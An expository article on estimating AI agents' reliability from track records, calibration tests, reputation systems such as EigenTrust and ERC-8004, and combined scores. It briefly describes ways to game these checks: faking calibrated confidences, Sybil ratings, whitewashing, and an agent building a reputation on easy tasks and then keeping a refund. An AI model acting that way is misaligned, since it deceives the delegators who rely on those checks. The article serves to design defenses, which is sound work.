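METR's time horizon curve has this form, and difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person would need. If *β* = 1, doubling that time halves the odds of success. An agent that succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks has odds of 9 to 1. One-hour tasks take six times as long, so its odds on them would be 1.5 to 1, a success rate of 60%. The delegator needs a measure of difficulty, such as human completion times or other agents' success rates, that doesn't come from the agent's own results.

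A record can also look good because the agent chose its tasks. Suppose the airline gave the agent 100 refund requests, and it declined 40 and handled 54 of the other 60 correctly. Its success rate of 90% is a fair forecast as long as it can still decline. If the airline then requires it to handle every request, the record shows only that it would have handled between 54 and 94 of the 100 correctly. The airline should record refusals as well as results, and can narrow this range by assigning a random sample of requests that the agent isn't allowed to decline.

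After a change of model or prompt, the old record describes a different agent, though often a similar one. The airline can keep part of that record as a prior. If it gives the 180 successes in 200 a tenth of their original weight, they count as 18 in 20. When the new version then succeeds on only five of its first ten refunds, the forecast falls to 24/32, or 0.75. Keeping the full record would give 0.877, and discarding it would give 0.5. The right weight depends on how much performance changed after earlier updates, so an operator should record which version handled each task.

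Agents can also change without notice, for instance when a website they use changes. Discounting by age handles this by multiplying the old counts by a factor *γ* before adding each new outcome *y*:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+y,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+(1-y),$$

where *α* and *β* are the discounted numbers of successes and failures and the forecast is *α*/(*α* + *β*). The total approaches 1/(1 − *γ*), so *γ* = 0.9 keeps about ten tasks' worth of evidence and *γ* = 0.99 keeps about 100. With *γ* = 0.9, seven failures after a long run of successes bring the forecast just below 0.5. Without discounting, seven failures after 100 successes would leave it at 0.93.

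Forgetting old results faster makes the forecast noisier. It also limits how low a failure rate the delegator can demonstrate. With only 100 tasks' worth of evidence, a delegator can never show that the agent's failure rate is much below 3%, however long the agent works without a failure.

The remaining problem is having few cases of the relevant kind. Suppose an agent has got two of four refunds right, but its success rates on other kinds of task average 0.9. Using only the refunds gives a forecast of 0.5, while pooling everything would give close to 0.9. A compromise is to turn the other task types into a prior worth *k* tasks. If *m* is the average success rate across types and *v* is the variance between them, then

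$$k=\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1 .$$

If the types' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.09, *k* is about 10, so the prior is equivalent to nine successes and one failure. Adding the four refunds gives 11/14, or 0.79. If the standard deviation is only 0.03, *k* is about 99 and the forecast is 0.88, because refunds are then unlikely to differ much from the other types.

Pooling works only if the task types are related in ways that affect success. A refund and a seat change may look alike in a chat log but require different tools and rules. Tomašev and colleagues list task features such as complexity, uncertainty, duration and amount of context required, which a delegator could use to group tasks.

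### TRAVOS

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, built the beta estimate into TRAVOS, a trust model for software agents that deal with one another in open networks. TRAVOS starts from the uniform prior and measures the estimate's certainty by calculating the probability that the true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the forecast. With a margin of 0.1, that probability is about 0.86 after 18 successes in 20 and above 0.99 after 180 in 200. An agent that requires 0.95 would therefore ask other agents for their records after the 20 trials, but rely on its own record after the 200.

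Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market of 101 providers, whose true success rates ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Estimates based only on direct experience became more accurate as the number of interactions grew. The providers' success rates stayed constant during the simulation, but Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that assuming constant behavior is often unsafe. TRAVOS also doesn't give older interactions less weight or account for how similar tasks are.

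### Σ-Mem

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) combines both in a memory for groups of language models. A central model receives answers to the same question from several other models and must choose one, often without being able to check them. The memory records which models have been right on which kinds of question.

The central model first turns each question into a list of numbers *φ*, scaled to length 1, so that similar questions point in similar directions. Each answering model has a table of numbers *M*, which starts at zero. Once the correct answer is known, the system updates the table with

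$$M\leftarrow\gamma M+\eta\,c\,\phi\phi^{\top},$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *η* sets the size of the update. For a new question with direction *φ*, the model's score is *φ*ᵀ*Mφ*. Writing out all the past updates shows what the score contains:

$$\phi^{\top}M\phi=\eta\sum_i \gamma^{\,\text{age}_i}\,c_i\,(\phi_i\cdot\phi)^2 .$$

Each past answer counts for or against the model, with a weight that depends on the answer's age and on how similar the old question is to the new one. Before the discount for age, an answer has a weight of 0.81 if the similarity is 0.9, and 0.01 if it is 0.1. Unlike the beta estimate, the score isn't a probability. A score near zero can mean that the model has no relevant record or that about half of its relevant answers were right.

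Feng and colleagues prove that a steady record will eventually stand out from random variation if the model's accuracy on a kind of question stays constant. How much it stands out depends on the decay factor, *γ*. With *γ* = 0.9, their 95% guarantee doesn't apply even to a model that is always right, because the bound on the noise exceeds the largest possible signal. With *γ* = 0.99, it applies to models that are right more than about 69% of the time. A larger *γ*, which means slower forgetting, does better in the proof because the proof assumes that accuracy never changes. Feng and colleagues note that if accuracy does change, a larger *γ* makes the memory slower to adapt.

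The system can use the scores in three ways. Before any model answers, routing sends the question to the model with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the models that gave each answer. Steering uses the memory to alter the central model's activations while that model judges whether to trust each answer. A second table, which tracks whether models tend to be right on the same questions, then adjusts the choice.

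The main experiments used three small models with different strengths: Gemma-3-4B for mathematics, Phi-4-mini for questions about retrieved text, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for code. Five Qwen models, from 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, each served as the central model in turn. Feng and colleagues trained the system on 2,963 tasks and tested it on 2,685 tasks from other datasets.

To simulate a change in who was reliable, they swapped right answers from the model that was usually best on a dataset with wrong answers from a weaker one. They did this for 0%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the tasks where such a swap was possible. As a simpler comparison, they used a beta estimate with *γ* = 0.9 and one record per model for all task types. These are the shares of correct answers with the largest central model, Qwen3.5-9B, next to the result of always choosing whichever single model was best in that test:

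| Swapped | Central model alone | With steering | Routing | Discounted beta estimate | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 66.0% | 56.2% | 58.2% | 62.9% |
| 70% | 69.7% | 71.4% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| 90% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% |

Without swaps, remembering the kind of question helped a lot. The beta estimate did worse than always choosing Gemma, probably because its record covered only about ten recent tasks on mixed subjects. A separate beta record for each subject would have been a stronger baseline for Σ-Mem. With 90% swaps, Qwen2.5-Coder was the best choice on most tasks, so the beta estimate did nearly as well as steering.

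At 50%, steering made four of the five central models less accurate. Feng and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous history, since half of it supports each preference. But the history was still useful, because Qwen2.5-Coder was right on 62.9% of the tasks and the other two on less than 45%. Always choosing Qwen2.5-Coder would have beaten both routing and the beta estimate. The swaps were also scattered through a shuffled series of tasks, so the test doesn't closely resemble a model update that changes an agent from one day to the next.

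Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest central model, gained the most from steering. Without steering, it chose Gemma's answer on about 1,830 of the 2,685 tasks, regardless of the share of swaps. At 90% swaps, steering raised its accuracy from 46.2% to 71.1%. Adding one or two unfamiliar models to the group produced a similar pattern. Steering helped every central model at 0% and 90% swaps and hurt four of the five at 50%.

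Feng and colleagues also tested Σ-Mem on 17,403 questions from six benchmarks outside its training subjects. Routing answered about 60.7% correctly, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and 57.5% for the best single model. But the majority vote beat routing on five of the six benchmarks. Routing's overall lead came from BBH, a set of hard reasoning questions on which Gemma scored 28.7% and the other two models scored below 13%. A track record is most useful when one agent is much better than the others, because in a majority vote the weaker agents can outvote it when it is right.

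Accuracy rose as the share of questions whose outcomes were revealed grew from 5% to 100%. In the ordinary experiments, the memory recorded whether each model was right, including those whose answers the system didn't use. A delegator that gives each task to one agent sees only that agent's outcome, so its records would grow more slowly.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A track record can also include the confidence an agent reported for each task. Good calibration doesn't by itself show that the agent knows anything about its tasks. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be well calibrated over the long run without any such knowledge, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

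The forecasting method has to involve chance. If the forecasts follow a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can make tasks fail whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 and succeed whenever it is lower, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. But if the forecaster chooses at random between 0.49 and 0.51, the opponent has to choose the outcome before knowing whether the forecast will be above or below 0.5.

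*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a simplified version of the proof, which treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and an opponent. The forecaster's loss is the reliability term of the Brier score, its penalty for miscalibration. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, which may be random, it could work out each task's chance of success, round it to the nearest multiple of 1/*k*, and keep its expected loss below a limit that shrinks as *k* grows. The minimax theorem of game theory then guarantees that one randomized forecasting strategy keeps the expected loss below the same limit against every opponent, even if the forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy.

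The result holds only if the forecaster learns each outcome before making later forecasts and the opponent cannot see the random draw in advance. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) reports that the error of such methods shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, and that no method can do better in general. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many tasks.

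*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the problem beyond calibration. It covers any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of tasks and has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the tasks can also pass it with at least 95% probability, on every possible sequence of outcomes. For example, if the test has only one task and the true probability of success is 0.7, the task will fail three times in ten, so the test has to accept a forecast of 0.7 whether the task succeeds or fails. A forecaster who knows nothing about the task can therefore pass by saying 0.7.

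Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests. Shmaya showed that the problem remains even if the test doesn't have to reach a verdict in finite time, as long as it uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes.

A language model without memory between tasks can't carry out these strategies by itself, but its operator could by adding a program that replaces the model's confidence with numbers the program generates. The same technique can also be used honestly, to keep forecasts calibrated when the tasks change.

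### How to expose an uninformed forecaster

The easiest defense is to measure discrimination as well as calibration. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, always correctly, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. But a proper score, such as the Brier score, can't serve as a pass mark, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are. If each day had a random 50% chance of rain, 0.25 would be the best expected score. Foster and Vohra therefore recommend proper scores for comparing forecasters but not for certifying one alone.

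Comparison also fits the decision a delegator actually has to make. *On comparison of expert* (2017) asks whether a tester who has rejected the only available expert should find another or follow their own intuition.

Cross-calibration compares forecasters by checking each one's calibration separately for each forecast the other gives. Suppose one agent always reports a 0.7 chance of success, while another reports 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.5 on the rest, and both are calibrated. On the tasks where the second agent reports 0.9, the first reports 0.7 although 90% succeed, so it fails the test. The comparison works if at least one forecaster is informed. Citing other work, Foster and Vohra report that if none is informed, forecasters can still produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test.

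A delegator can also use what it knows about the tasks to limit which forecasts it accepts. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows why this is necessary. Suppose a forecaster must assign a probability to every sequence of ten outcomes, and passes if the actual sequence gets a higher probability than it would have under ten fair coin flips. An ignorant forecaster can pick one of the 1,024 sequences at random, give it zero probability and raise all the others slightly. It then fails only if the sequence it picked occurs.

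If the delegator knows that the outcomes follow some restricted family of patterns, it can reject forecasts outside that family. Pomatto identifies the families for which a reliable test exists and shows that the test can simply require the forecaster to give the actual outcomes a higher probability than a benchmark with a broad prior does. For independent tasks with the same unknown success rate, a benchmark with a uniform prior uses the beta-binomial estimate, so the agent would have to outperform a forecast of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* tasks, updated after every task. The ignorant forecaster's trick no longer works, because the delegator accepts only forecasts with a constant success rate.

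Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) note in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but that these tests have to use forecasts for events that never happened. Such forecasts are hard to get from a human expert, but an operator could run copies of a software agent on altered histories and record what each copy predicts.

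## Building a reputation from other parties' reports

An airline considering a refund agent for the first time has no experience with it, but can ask other airlines how the agent did for them. It can't just add up the successes and failures they report, because the reports may not correctly record whether each refund succeeded. One airline may not have noticed that a refund failed, another may mark the agent down for slow replies, and a third may own the agent or compete with its owner. A reputation system, which combines such reports into a shared estimate of the agent's reliability, therefore has to assess the raters as well as the agent.

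### The beta reputation system

In 2002, Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published the beta reputation system for online markets. It pools everyone's ratings of an agent and applies the beta-binomial estimate to the totals. With *r* good ratings and *s* bad ones, the score is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

An agent with 8 good and 12 bad ratings scores 9/22, or 0.41. If its owner opens 500 accounts and gives the agent one good rating from each, the score rises to 509/522, or 0.975. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Even 108 fake ratings would raise the score to 0.9. The attack also makes the estimate look more certain, because it increases the total number of ratings.

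Jøsang and Ismail's defense is to discount each rating according to how far the delegator trusts the rater. The discount comes from subjective logic, Jøsang's method for reasoning with incomplete evidence, which divides an opinion about an agent into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

The three add up to 1, and *b* + *u*/2 equals the beta score. Reporting all three distinguishes agents with the same score but different numbers of ratings. An agent with no ratings and one with 50 good and 50 bad ratings both score 0.5, but the uncertainty is 1 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

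The delegator forms an opinion about the rater in the same way, by counting how many of its past reports were accurate. If *b_R* is the delegator's belief in the rater, the discounted opinion about the agent is

$$b'=b_R\,b,\qquad d'=b_R\,d,\qquad u'=1-b_R(b+d).$$

Suppose the airline has checked 20 of a rater's past reports and found 18 accurate, so *b_R* is 18/22, or 0.82. The rater now reports 40 good and 10 bad results for the refund agent. At face value, these give a score of 0.79. After discounting, belief is 0.63, disbelief 0.16 and uncertainty 0.21, for a score of 0.74. The 50 ratings count as much as about seven of the airline's own observations, and no number of additional ratings from this rater would raise that above nine.

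The airline gives no weight to ratings from accounts it knows nothing about, so the 500 new accounts would leave the score at 0.41. The attacker can respond by earning credibility first. If each account files three accurate reports about other agents, its fake rating counts as half a rating, and the 500 accounts together raise the score to 0.95. That attack requires 1,500 accurate reports. The defense also affects honest newcomers, whose ratings count for nothing at first.

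The discount loses some usable information. If a rater is wrong nine times in ten, the airline would do well to believe the opposite of what the rater reports, but the formula gives those reports little weight. Adding up the discounted ratings also assumes the raters' evidence is independent. If two airlines share a back office and both report on the same ten refunds, those refunds count twice.

The beta estimate is still in use. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents look up other agents' experience of a tool or data source before using it. Cairn uses a beta estimate that gives old ratings less weight, and it requires raters to submit evidence.

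### EigenTrust

In a large network, most raters are strangers to the delegator. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks. It weights each rater's reports by the rater's own reputation, which depends on who rated it.

Each agent counts its good dealings with every other agent, subtracts the bad ones and replaces negative results with zero. It then divides by its total, so that agent *i* gives agent *j* a share *c_ij* of its trust. The system repeatedly passes trust along these shares:

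$$t_j\leftarrow\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i .$$

In this example, four agents, X, Y, V and W, each start with 0.25 trust. X gives three quarters of its trust to Y and one quarter to V, which once did a small job well for X. Y gives all its trust to X. V and W are working together, and each gives all its trust to the other. In the first round, X receives 0.25 from Y, and Y receives 0.19 from X. V receives 0.06 from X and 0.25 from W, and W receives 0.25 from V.

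| Agent | Start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Final value if X is trusted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| V | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| W | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

V and W receive trust from outside but never pass any back, so they eventually hold all of it. EigenTrust counters this by choosing some agents to trust in advance and returning a fixed fraction *a* of all trust to them in every round:

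$$t_j\leftarrow(1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i+a\,p_j ,$$

where *p_j* is agent *j*'s share of the advance trust. The last column shows the result when *a* is 0.2 and X is the only agent trusted in advance. V and W still hold 38% of the trust between them because of one small job. Without that job they would have nothing. EigenTrust assumes that an agent that does good work also gives honest ratings, and V got in by doing the first without the second.

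The values add up to 1 across the network, so they can rank agents but can't predict how often an agent will succeed. X's score of 0.38 doesn't mean it completes 38% of its tasks.

### Reputation that varies by topic

EigenTrust would let an agent that is known for good translations vouch for a refund agent with full weight. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, replaces the single value with a list of 384 numbers. The list works like an arrow, whose direction represents the agent's fields of expertise and whose length represents the amount of reputation. The text of each interaction between two agents also gets a direction, *e*, of length 1. In the version that did best on the main test, an agent with reputation *R* passes on only the part that points the same way as the interaction:

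$$f(R,e)=\max(0,\,R\cdot e)\;e .$$

With just two topics, an agent with a reputation of 3 in medicine and 1 in finance would pass on 3 through a medical job and 1 through a finance job. Agent *j*'s new reputation is then

$$R_j\leftarrow\alpha\sum_i w_{ij}\,f(R_i,e_{ij})+(1-\alpha)\,T_j+C_j .$$

The weights *w_ij* divide what each agent passes on, and interactions that involve a payment count three times as much as others. *T_j* comes from the agent's published content, and *C_j* from outside evidence such as its standing on other platforms. Because *α* (0.85) is below 1, repeated updates always settle on the same values.

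Seliuchenko, who works for the agent company Robutler, tested TrustFlow on 50 agents in eight fields. Of their 682 interactions, 612 had no readable text, so the system guessed the topic from the two agents' profiles. For ten search queries, 78% of the agents in the top five came from the right field. Seliuchenko then simulated four attacks:

| Attack | Share of top five in the right field |
|---|---|
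| None | 78% |
| Two finance agents boost each other and contact agents in other fields | 78% |
| Two medical agents boost each other and contact others in medicine | 74% |
| An agent routes reputation through a clean intermediary | 78% |
| Five finance agents boost one another in a ring | 80% |

Ten queries give 50 places, so the largest drop is two places. But this measure is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because it counts a malicious finance agent as a correct result for a finance query. That may be why the ring appeared to improve the results. The attackers' ranks are better evidence. In one test, two malicious agents made 148 contacts with others and still ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50. No attack used more than a handful of fake agents, though. Each fake agent that publishes convincing content starts with some reputation, so an attack with 500 of them could be more effective.

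### Other attacks and their defenses

An agent with a bad reputation can abandon its identity and register under a new one, which is known as whitewashing. Under the beta system, the agent that scores 0.41 would come back with 0.5. One defense is to start newcomers lower. With one imaginary success and four imaginary failures, a newcomer scores 0.2 while the old identity scores 9/25, or 0.36, so starting over would lower the agent's score. However, honest newcomers also start at 0.2. The other defense is to make identities expensive, but a $100 registration fee won't stop an agent that can keep a $686 refund under each new name.

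An agent can also build a good reputation on easy tasks. After 200 successful seat changes, it scores 201/202, or 0.995. If it then keeps a $5,000 refund for itself, its score drops only to 0.990. Scoring each type of task separately helps, as does giving more weight to ratings of expensive tasks. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score alone does not limit how much money a buyer may risk on an agent. A buyer therefore also needs a cap on each payment.

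A stake is a deposit that the agent loses if someone catches it cheating. If the agent gains *g* by cheating and the chance of detection is *q*, the deposit has to exceed *g*/*q* to deter cheating. For the $686 refund, the threshold is about $858 if the system catches 80% of thefts, but $13,720 if it catches only 5%.

One way to detect faulty work is independent re-execution, in which another party repeats a sample of the agent's tasks and compares the results. This works well for calculations but is harder for translations, since two good translations can differ. Repeating a passenger's refund would pay them twice, so the checker has to inspect the bank's records instead.

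Colluding parties with genuine accounts can trade good ratings. A reputation system can make this harder by accepting ratings only from parties that have paid the agent. Fake customers then need real money, but if the agent's owner also controls their accounts, the owner can send the payments back to them and lose only the transaction fees. Counting all of an owner's accounts as one rater prevents the owner from multiplying ratings this way, but it requires a way to identify which accounts belong to the same owner.

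If the agent can rate its customers, a dissatisfied customer may say nothing for fear of a retaliatory bad rating, and the ratings that remain are too favorable. To prevent this, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative ratings in 2008. Another solution is to hide each rating until both parties have submitted theirs.

### Peer prediction

All these defenses weaken when nobody can check the outcome, as with the quality of a summary or a piece of advice. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays raters according to how well their reports predict other raters' reports.

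Suppose half of an agent's translations are good, and each rater judges a translation correctly 80% of the time. A rater who judges a translation good should expect a second rater to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The operator turns a report of "good" into a forecast of 0.68 that the second rater will also say "good", and a report of "bad" into a forecast of 0.32. It pays the first rater one minus the Brier penalty for that forecast. If the second rater is honest, a first rater who judges the translation good earns 0.78 on average by saying so and 0.65 by lying. The payoffs are the same for a rater who judges it bad, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by lying while the others are honest.

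Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always says "good" without reading anything, each rater earns 0.90, and a rater who switches to "bad" earns 0.54. Raters earn more in this uninformative equilibrium than they do by being honest, and they do less work.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a partial solution in 2013. Their method gives two raters a point when they agree on the same task and subtracts a point when their reports on different tasks agree. Raters who always say "good" earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest raters agree 68% of the time on the same translation and 50% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.18 on average.

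Raters can still do better by basing their ratings on something easy to see, such as length. If they all rate a translation as good whenever it is longer than a page, and half of the translations are, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Language models may do this without colluding. If confident wording sways several judges, as it did Advani's, they could all agree and be wrong. The operator can guard against this by having an expert check a random sample of the ratings.

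### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for an open reputation system on blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) first appeared as a draft in August 2025, and the system went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* reports that the standard was written by people from the Ethereum Foundation, the wallet maker MetaMask, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Google.

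The specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from the agent's clients and can return an average.
- The validation registry records independent checks. The agent's owner sends a piece of work to a validator, which returns a result from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own deposit at risk, or verify a cryptographic proof that a certain model produced the output.

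The owner chooses the validator, so a result of 100 is only as reliable as the validator chosen. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) describes ERC-8294, a draft extension that the Pocket Network Foundation and partners such as the company Synaptika are promoting. The extension would let a client require validators from a minimum number of separate operators.

A feedback record contains the agent's number, the rater's address, a value and up to two free-text labels, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file with details of the task and proof of payment. An earlier version of the specification limited the value to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to sign an authorization for each rater. According to that version, requiring authorization wouldn't prevent Sybil attacks. It would also have let an agent refuse raters it expected to be critical.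 The live system has neither rule and bars only the agent's owner and authorized operators from rating it.

Some records don't describe the agent's work. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page from a blockchain explorer, shows a perfect score of 100 for an agent, but the comment praises ERC-8004 itself for being easy to use.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

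| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
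| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

They flagged raters whose accounts traced back to the same original source of funds. Shared funding doesn't prove manipulation, since a company might have good reason to fund many accounts. But the largest groups also rated long lists of agents with the same few scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

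The average in the reputation registry is easy to manipulate because the values have no fixed scale. Some raters recorded an agent's revenue in dollars, and ratings labeled "review" mixed scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to zero.

Limiting values to 100 would prevent this trick but not repeated ratings. To raise an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ*, an attacker needs

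$$k=\left\lceil \frac{n(\tau-m)}{100-\tau}\right\rceil$$

ratings of 100. An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 needs 20 fake ones to reach 90. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one, because most agents had so few ratings. On Base, that would cost $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments. The sums at stake were small too, so the measurements don't show how the system would hold up if agents handled serious money. The validation registry, which is meant for such cases, wasn't yet running on any of the three blockchains.

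Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed units for each label, costs that rise with the value at stake, and caps on the influence of each rater and of groups of related accounts. They also suggest replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean. A median resists a few extreme ratings but fails once more than half are fake. The group caps therefore matter more on Base and BNB Smart Chain, where flagged raters supplied 93% and 96% of the ratings.

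EigenTrust and TrustFlow would also have little data to use. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis of the Ethereum data, found that agents rarely rate one another and that the network of ratings is sparse.

### Identity

A reputation is useful only if the agent that earned it also does the next task. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings transfer with it. *Agent8*, a page on another explorer, RNWY, shows an agent with about 1,200 reviews whose token has been transferred six times. Such transfers may only move a token between one owner's wallets, but they could also let a buyer acquire a good reputation and abuse it.

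The agent can also change while its owner stays the same. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, an AI developer pointed out that the registered identity doesn't include the underlying language model. An operator could earn ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. If each rating recorded the model version, delegators could discount older ratings, but someone would have to verify the version.

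One agent may also have several identities. The proposal *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* comes from a developer whose agent has a separate identity and score on each of three blockchains, with no on-chain proof that the three belong to the same agent. Owners can list an agent's other identities in its registration file, but nobody checks the list, and an owner whose agent has a bad score on one blockchain has an incentive to leave that identity out.

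Other proposals would have third parties verify identities. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* defines checks of an agent's website and wallet that produce risk scores from 0 to 100. These checks can reveal an insecure site or a suspicious wallet, but not how often the agent gets refunds right. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a certificate authority vouches for each agent's identity, and the agent signs records of its prompts, tool calls and results. The signature shows who submitted a record but doesn't establish that the record is true. The system can also take an agent's deposit or revoke its permissions. These penalties are harder to escape if getting a new certificate requires proof of who is applying.

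Identifying raters would also make Sybil attacks harder, but it would reduce their privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* notes that anyone can already list all of a client's feedback on an agent and use it to infer trading patterns. If each address were also linked to a verified name, an airline's competitors could see which agents the airline used and when.

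## Combining several scores into one estimate

An airline may have a track record for its refund agent, a reputation score from other airlines, and the agent's stated confidence in today's refund. The track record might support a forecast of 0.70 while the agent claims 0.95. To combine all three, the airline needs to know how much information each one adds beyond the other two.

### Weighing a self-report by its record

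The airline can start from the track record and treat the self-report as evidence, much as a doctor treats a test result. It has to know how much more often the agent makes such a claim when it succeeds than when it fails. Suppose that, on past tasks, the agent claimed a confidence of at least 0.9 on 80% of its successes and 40% of its failures. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{claim})}{\Pr(\text{failure}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{success})}{\Pr(\text{failure})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{claim}\mid\text{success})}{\Pr(\text{claim}\mid\text{failure})} .$$

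The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the claim doubles the odds of success. A base rate of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3, and doubling them gives 14 to 3, a probability of 0.82. If the agent reports less than 0.9, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, and the estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.44. An agent that claims near-certainty every time has a ratio of 1, so its claims don't change the estimate.

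Platt scaling also corrects a self-report, but the base rate of the labelled tasks is built into the correction, whereas a likelihood ratio can be applied to a different base rate. In the earlier example, the forecasts were 0.94 for simple refunds and 0.57 for complicated ones, and a confident claim would raise them to 0.97 and 0.73 if the ratio is the same for both kinds of refund. Estimating the ratio also takes many labelled failures. If the 40% came from 12 of 30 failures, the true share could plausibly be between 23% and 59%, which puts the estimate of 0.82 between 0.76 and 0.89.

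An operator can multiply the odds again using other evidence about the same output. The test suite described earlier passed 95% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 3.2. For a coding agent with the same record, a confident claim and a passed test together would give a 0.94 probability that the patch is correct. But if the agent ran the tests before stating its confidence, that confidence may only reflect the test result, and multiplying by both ratios would count the result twice. With enough labelled tasks, the operator can avoid this by fitting the weights of the two signals together, which gives less weight to signals that overlap.

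### Adding log-odds

The same rule works for several agents. Let *e_i* be the report of agent *i*, and let *π* be the base rate. If the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that they are unrelated among tasks with the same outcome, their likelihood ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(y=1\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{\Pr(y=0\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\Pr(e_i\mid y=1)}{\Pr(e_i\mid y=0)} .$$

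Suppose three agents check whether a refund went through, and each is right 80% of the time whether or not it did. Each "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the agents' errors are independent and we start from even odds, three "yes" answers give odds of 4³ = 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985. If the three are copies of one agent that always answer alike, the second and third "yes" add no information, and the probability is 0.80.

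Agents that report probabilities need a correction, because each probability already includes the base rate. Writing *ℓ*(*c*) for the log-odds ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), the combined estimate *c* satisfies

$$\ell(c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(c_i)-(n-1)\,\ell(\pi).$$

Adding several agents' log-odds counts the base rate once per agent, which can reverse the conclusion. If 70% of refunds succeed and three calibrated agents with independent evidence each report a 0.6 chance of success, the combined estimate is 0.38, because each report is below the base rate and is therefore evidence of failure. Adding the log-odds alone would give 0.77.

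### Averaging, logarithmic pooling and extremizing

A delegator rarely knows how far the agents' evidence overlaps, so people often use simpler rules. Linear averaging takes the mean of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes the mean of their log-odds. Extremizing multiplies that mean by a factor *a* greater than 1, which pushes the result away from one half:

$$\ell(c)=\frac{a}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(c_i).$$

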